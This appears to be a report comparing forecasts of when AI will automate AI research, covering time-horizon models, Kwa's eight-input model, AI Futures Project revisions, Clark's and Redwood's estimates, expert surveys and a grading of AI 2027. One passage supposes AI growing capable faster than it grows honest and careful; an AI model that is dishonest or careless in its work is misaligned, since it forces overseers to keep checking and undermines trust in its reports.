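The curvature of the time-horizon trend matters more than any other assumption about it. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. A four-hour horizon would then reach 125 years in 2.7 years, compared with 5.3 years if every doubling took four months, and it would become infinite after 40 months. With Kokotajlo's other settings from December 2025, the Automated Coder arrived in 2029 if the trend accelerated in this way, in 2034 if it was a steady exponential, and in 2030 if it was a steady exponential at the recent rate of four months per doubling.

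METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises this sensitivity. Its author, Thomas Kwa, found that changing the one setting that controls the acceleration could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He thinks time horizon is too poorly defined to determine that setting, so he built a model that doesn't use time horizon and has eight inputs instead of 33.

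Kwa's model tracks the share of AI research that AI has automated, *f*. People do only the remaining work, so their labour goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as far. Research output is

[*L*/(1 − *f*)]^*α* × *C*^*ζ*,

where *L* is human labour, *C* is computing power, and *α* and *ζ* (zeta) are how much each contributes. At 99% automation, people's labour goes a hundred times as far. But if *α* is 0.2, near the middle of Kwa's range, this makes research only about 2.5 times as productive with the same chips.

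The median date for 99% automation in Kwa's model is 2032. Kwa chose several cautious assumptions, including that AI never fully automates the work or develops superhuman research taste. He concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

That conclusion is too confident for a model that took about 15 hours to build, with inputs that Kwa calls "basically educated guesses". The most important guess is how much better AI must get to automate more of the work. In his range, going from 50% to 99% automation takes between about 1,000 and 240 million times as much effective compute. If effective compute grew 13-fold a year, the rate Kwa assumes for early 2026, that increase would take between 2.7 and 7.5 years. The model is still useful because it shows that a date in the early 2030s doesn't require an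 accelerating time horizon.

### Five years later, then two years earlier

AI 2027's title misled many readers about what its authors expected. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) explains that 2027 was their most likely single year, which can come well before the median. For example, if a forecaster gives 20% to 2027, 15% each to 2028 and 2029, and spreads the other half thinly over later decades, the most likely year is 2027 but the median is the end of 2029.

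Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the AI 2027 scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they started writing. When they published it in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI) had slipped to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. By AGI they mean AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Two versions of their forecasting model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for the superhuman coder. Lifland's own median for that milestone was 2030, because he suspected the model had errors.

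The new model of December 2025 moved the forecast date for the superhuman coder three to five years later. With an accelerating time horizon in both models and every input at its median, the date moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from expecting less help from AI before the milestone. The forecasters attribute roughly one year each to new estimates of the inputs (mostly for time horizons), slower growth in chips and staff, and counting the computing power that experiments need. Most of the change therefore came from better modelling rather than disappointing AI progress. Several newspapers made the shift look larger by comparing the old most likely year with the new median.

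In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland moved his by a similar amount, to mid-2030. Kokotajlo had said in December that he expected benchmark progress to slow, and that he would shorten his forecast if it didn't. The time horizon METR measured then more than doubled between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which was released less than three months later.

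The August 2026 update moved the forecasts slightly earlier. Brendan Halstead gave his own forecast for the first time, putting the chance of an Automated Coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. He considered the model's estimates of 70% and nearly 90% too confident.

One reason for the earlier dates was an unpublished test by a new group, P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste. Because of this result, Lifland raised his estimate of how quickly AI gains research taste. However, the test used only tasks with checkable answers, and agents have struggled most with research questions that don't have them.

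The forecasters also clarified their dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Their medians therefore don't allow for pauses such as Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for research. If a government halted the largest training runs, the Automated Coder could arrive years later than forecast, and that delay wouldn't show the forecast was wrong.

### Forecasts of full automation

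In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement. He gives a 30% chance by 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. If that means the end of 2027, his forecasts imply at least a 43% chance that the milestone arrives in 2028, given that it hasn't arrived earlier.

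Clark relies mainly on benchmarks. When SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software problems, came out in late 2023, the best model solved about 2% of the tasks. Claude Mythos Preview has since solved 93.9%. On PostTrainBench, in which agents turn small text-prediction models into useful assistants, the best agents scored 25% to 28% in April 2026, compared with 51% for the versions that companies' own researchers had trained. Clark argues that AI can already do much, and perhaps all, of the engineering, and that engineering drives most progress. On this view, AI could improve itself without brilliant ideas, though more slowly than with them.

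Clark is open about the weakest part of his case, which is creativity. When mathematicians directed a Gemini model at about 700 open problems, it produced 13 solutions, one of which they considered interesting. Clark also notes that AI has produced no more impressive insight in the ten years since AlphaGo's famous 37th move against Lee Sedol. His benchmarks support the claim about engineering much better than they support a 60% chance of full automation, because in every benchmark people chose the goal and how to score it.

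Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a little under a 30% chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, up from an earlier estimate of about 15%. Clark's estimate for a similar event by the same date is about twice as high.

Ajeya Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence that AI research adequacy, where AI alone can make some progress, should come within a couple of years. Parity could follow a couple of years later. Companies would then effectively have millions of researchers instead of thousands, so she expects supremacy within another year.

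OpenAI has set a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision. A September 2026 paper by more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Clark and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, cites tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Both dates are close to Kokotajlo's forecast for the Automated Coder, but neither milestone implies that people would be unnecessary.

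### Why others expect later dates

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. Those answers imply about a 40% chance by 2050. The median superforecaster, a person with an excellent record of forecasting on other questions, gave a median date of 2047. To count as AGI in the survey, an AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI could automate its own research long before it met that standard, so these forecasts don't directly contradict Clark's or Kokotajlo's.

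Forecasts in such surveys depend heavily on how the question is worded. According to the AI Futures Project, AI academics surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for machines that can fully automate every occupation. A machine that meets the first description should nearly meet the second, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had not thought the question through.

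The better arguments for later dates concern particular bottlenecks, such as data. AI may be unable to learn from real-world failures until they happen, as with Waymo's honking cars. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation between Cotra and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, Cotra describes Narayanan's point that people may not want to be the test subjects. AI research depends less on such failures, but Lifland worries that companies may also run short of data for training AI to do research, especially if AI-generated data is a poor substitute.

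Computing power may also explain some of the recent speed-up. Kokotajlo pointed out in December 2025 that companies had started using much more of it for reinforcement learning in 2024. They can't keep raising reinforcement learning's share once it makes up most of their training, so progress could fall back towards its older, slower rate. He expected this slowdown to begin soon. Progress instead accelerated in 2026, which counts against his timing but not his argument.

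Halstead suggests that reliability could become the bottleneck. If AI becomes more capable much faster than it becomes honest and careful, engineers will have to keep checking its work, and the speed-up will level off before the milestone. Kokotajlo names two other plausible gaps, learning continuously on the job and learning from as little data as people need, but he isn't sure that AI research requires either.

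Some sceptics accept the benchmark trends but question how much they show about AI's ability to do real work. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who expects AGI to take decades. He and Lifland disagree more about what the scores show about real work than about how fast they will rise, so another year of rising scores would do little to settle their dispute.

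### The forecasts by stage

The table groups the forecasts by the nearest stage, so dates are comparable only when their milestones are similar. Cotra's dates for parity and supremacy come from adding up her intervals.

| Stage | Forecaster | Milestone | Date or probability | Stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-speed equivalence, coding only | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 | April 2026 |
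| | Lifland | Automated Coder | Median mid-2030 | April 2026 |
| | Halstead | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030 | August 2026 |
| Human-speed equivalence | OpenAI | Automated AI researcher, supervised | March 2028 (target) | September 2026 |
| | Cotra | Parity in AI research | About 2030 | 2026 |
| Superhuman speed, coding only | AI 2027's two models | Superhuman coder | Medians 2027 and 2028 | April 2025 |
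| | AI Futures Model | Superhuman coder | December 2031 with median inputs | December 2025 |
| Close to autonomous self-replacement | Kwa | 99% of AI research automated | Median 2032 | February 2026 |
| Autonomous self-replacement | Cotra | Adequacy in AI research | Within a couple of years | 2026 |
| | Clark | AI that could build its successor alone | At least 60% by the end of 2028 | May 2026 |
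| | Redwood Research | Full automation of AI research | Just under 30% by the end of 2028 | 2026 |
| | Cotra | Supremacy in AI research | About 2031 | 2026 |
| Beyond all three | Kokotajlo | AGI | Median December 2030 | January 2026 |
| | Lifland | AGI | Median January 2035 | January 2026 |
| | Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AGI, by a demanding definition | Median 2050, if before 2100 | June 2026 |

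The two January medians for AGI are out of date. A reader commenting on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) noted that by August Kokotajlo's median was less than two and a half years away, which puts it before early 2029.

Clark doesn't say how quickly the AI would have to build its successor. If an AI that did so very slowly would count, his 60% forecast may be less bold than it looks next to Redwood Research's 30%.

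Forecasters also disagree about how far apart the milestones will be. AI 2027's simulation went from superhuman coder to superintelligence in about ten months. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median from full coding automation to superintelligence was about one year, and Lifland's was about two. The previous December, Lifland had given a 30% chance that it would take less than a year and a 40% chance that it would take more than three. Cotra's sequence takes about three years from adequacy to supremacy, but it starts from a much weaker AI and stops well short of superintelligence.

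Subtracting one median date from another can give the wrong gap, because the median wait between two events is not the same as the time between their median dates. In January, Lifland's medians for the Automated Coder and AGI were about two and a half years apart. Weeks later, he expected it to take about two years to get from the Automated Coder to superintelligence, which is harder to reach than AGI. These forecasts can be consistent because only the first gap comes from subtracting medians.

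The August update made the fastest takeoffs less likely, because the forecasting model now includes the time a company needs to train new AI models with each improved method. Halstead went further and assumed a one-in-four chance that unknown delays would make the step from Automated Coder to AGI take at least six months.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

Long-range forecasts have moved much earlier. In 2018, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was around 2070, and by the end of 2022 it was 2027. Lifland's median was 2060 in 2021 and had fallen to 2031 by April 2025. Cotra's 2020 report gave a median of 2050 for AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution. Tom Davidson's later model predicted AGI in 2040, but the AI Futures Project gets dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s when it updates the model for faster growth in computing power and faster progress in algorithms.

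One-year forecasts have done better. In a survey that opened in late 2024, 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI compared their predictions with what happened.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research engineering | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
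| FrontierMath, mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

Most respondents were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Yet the group underestimated revenue by almost half. Cotra, who came third, reports in Planned Obsolescence that she also greatly underestimated revenue and slightly overestimated benchmark progress.

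People who expected human-level machines by 2030 and people who expected them later made about equally accurate predictions for 2025, so these results can't show whose dates for automation to trust. People who are good at predicting a benchmark score a year ahead may not be good at judging what score an AI would need before it could replace researchers.

AI 2027 is easier to grade because it gave numerical predictions for a whole path. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimated that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. Scores on SWE-bench Verified were behind, at 74.5% in mid-2025 against a predicted 85%. AI's effect on the speed of research was also behind, mostly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of its starting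 level.

An August revision put overall progress at between 70% and 90% of the pace in AI 2027. AI 2027 put full coding automation 21 months after publication. At 75% of that pace, automation would take 28 months and arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028. The overall percentage obscures differences between the measures it averages, which include chips, revenue and public concern about AI. Public concern has little effect on how fast AI improves. The scenario's boldest claims are about what happens after coding is automated, so a good score so far is weak support for them.

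Two of AI 2027's predictions for the end of 2026 relate more directly to the milestones. It predicted that AI would make research 1.9 times as fast. METR's November assessment of Anthropic implies about 1.7 times, though it compares progress with an earlier period in which AI already helped a little. The scenario's timing also implied an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks. In November, the best models had a 50% horizon of about one working week. If their 80% horizon is a fifth as long, as METR's earlier data suggests, it is about one working day. Reaching three weeks would take four more doublings, or 14 months at the latest rate.

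Anthropic has said it expects "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave this about a 6% chance, using a more precise definition of its own. Redwood credited Anthropic for making a prediction, but wished the company had also predicted intermediate milestones so that outsiders could check its progress before the deadline.
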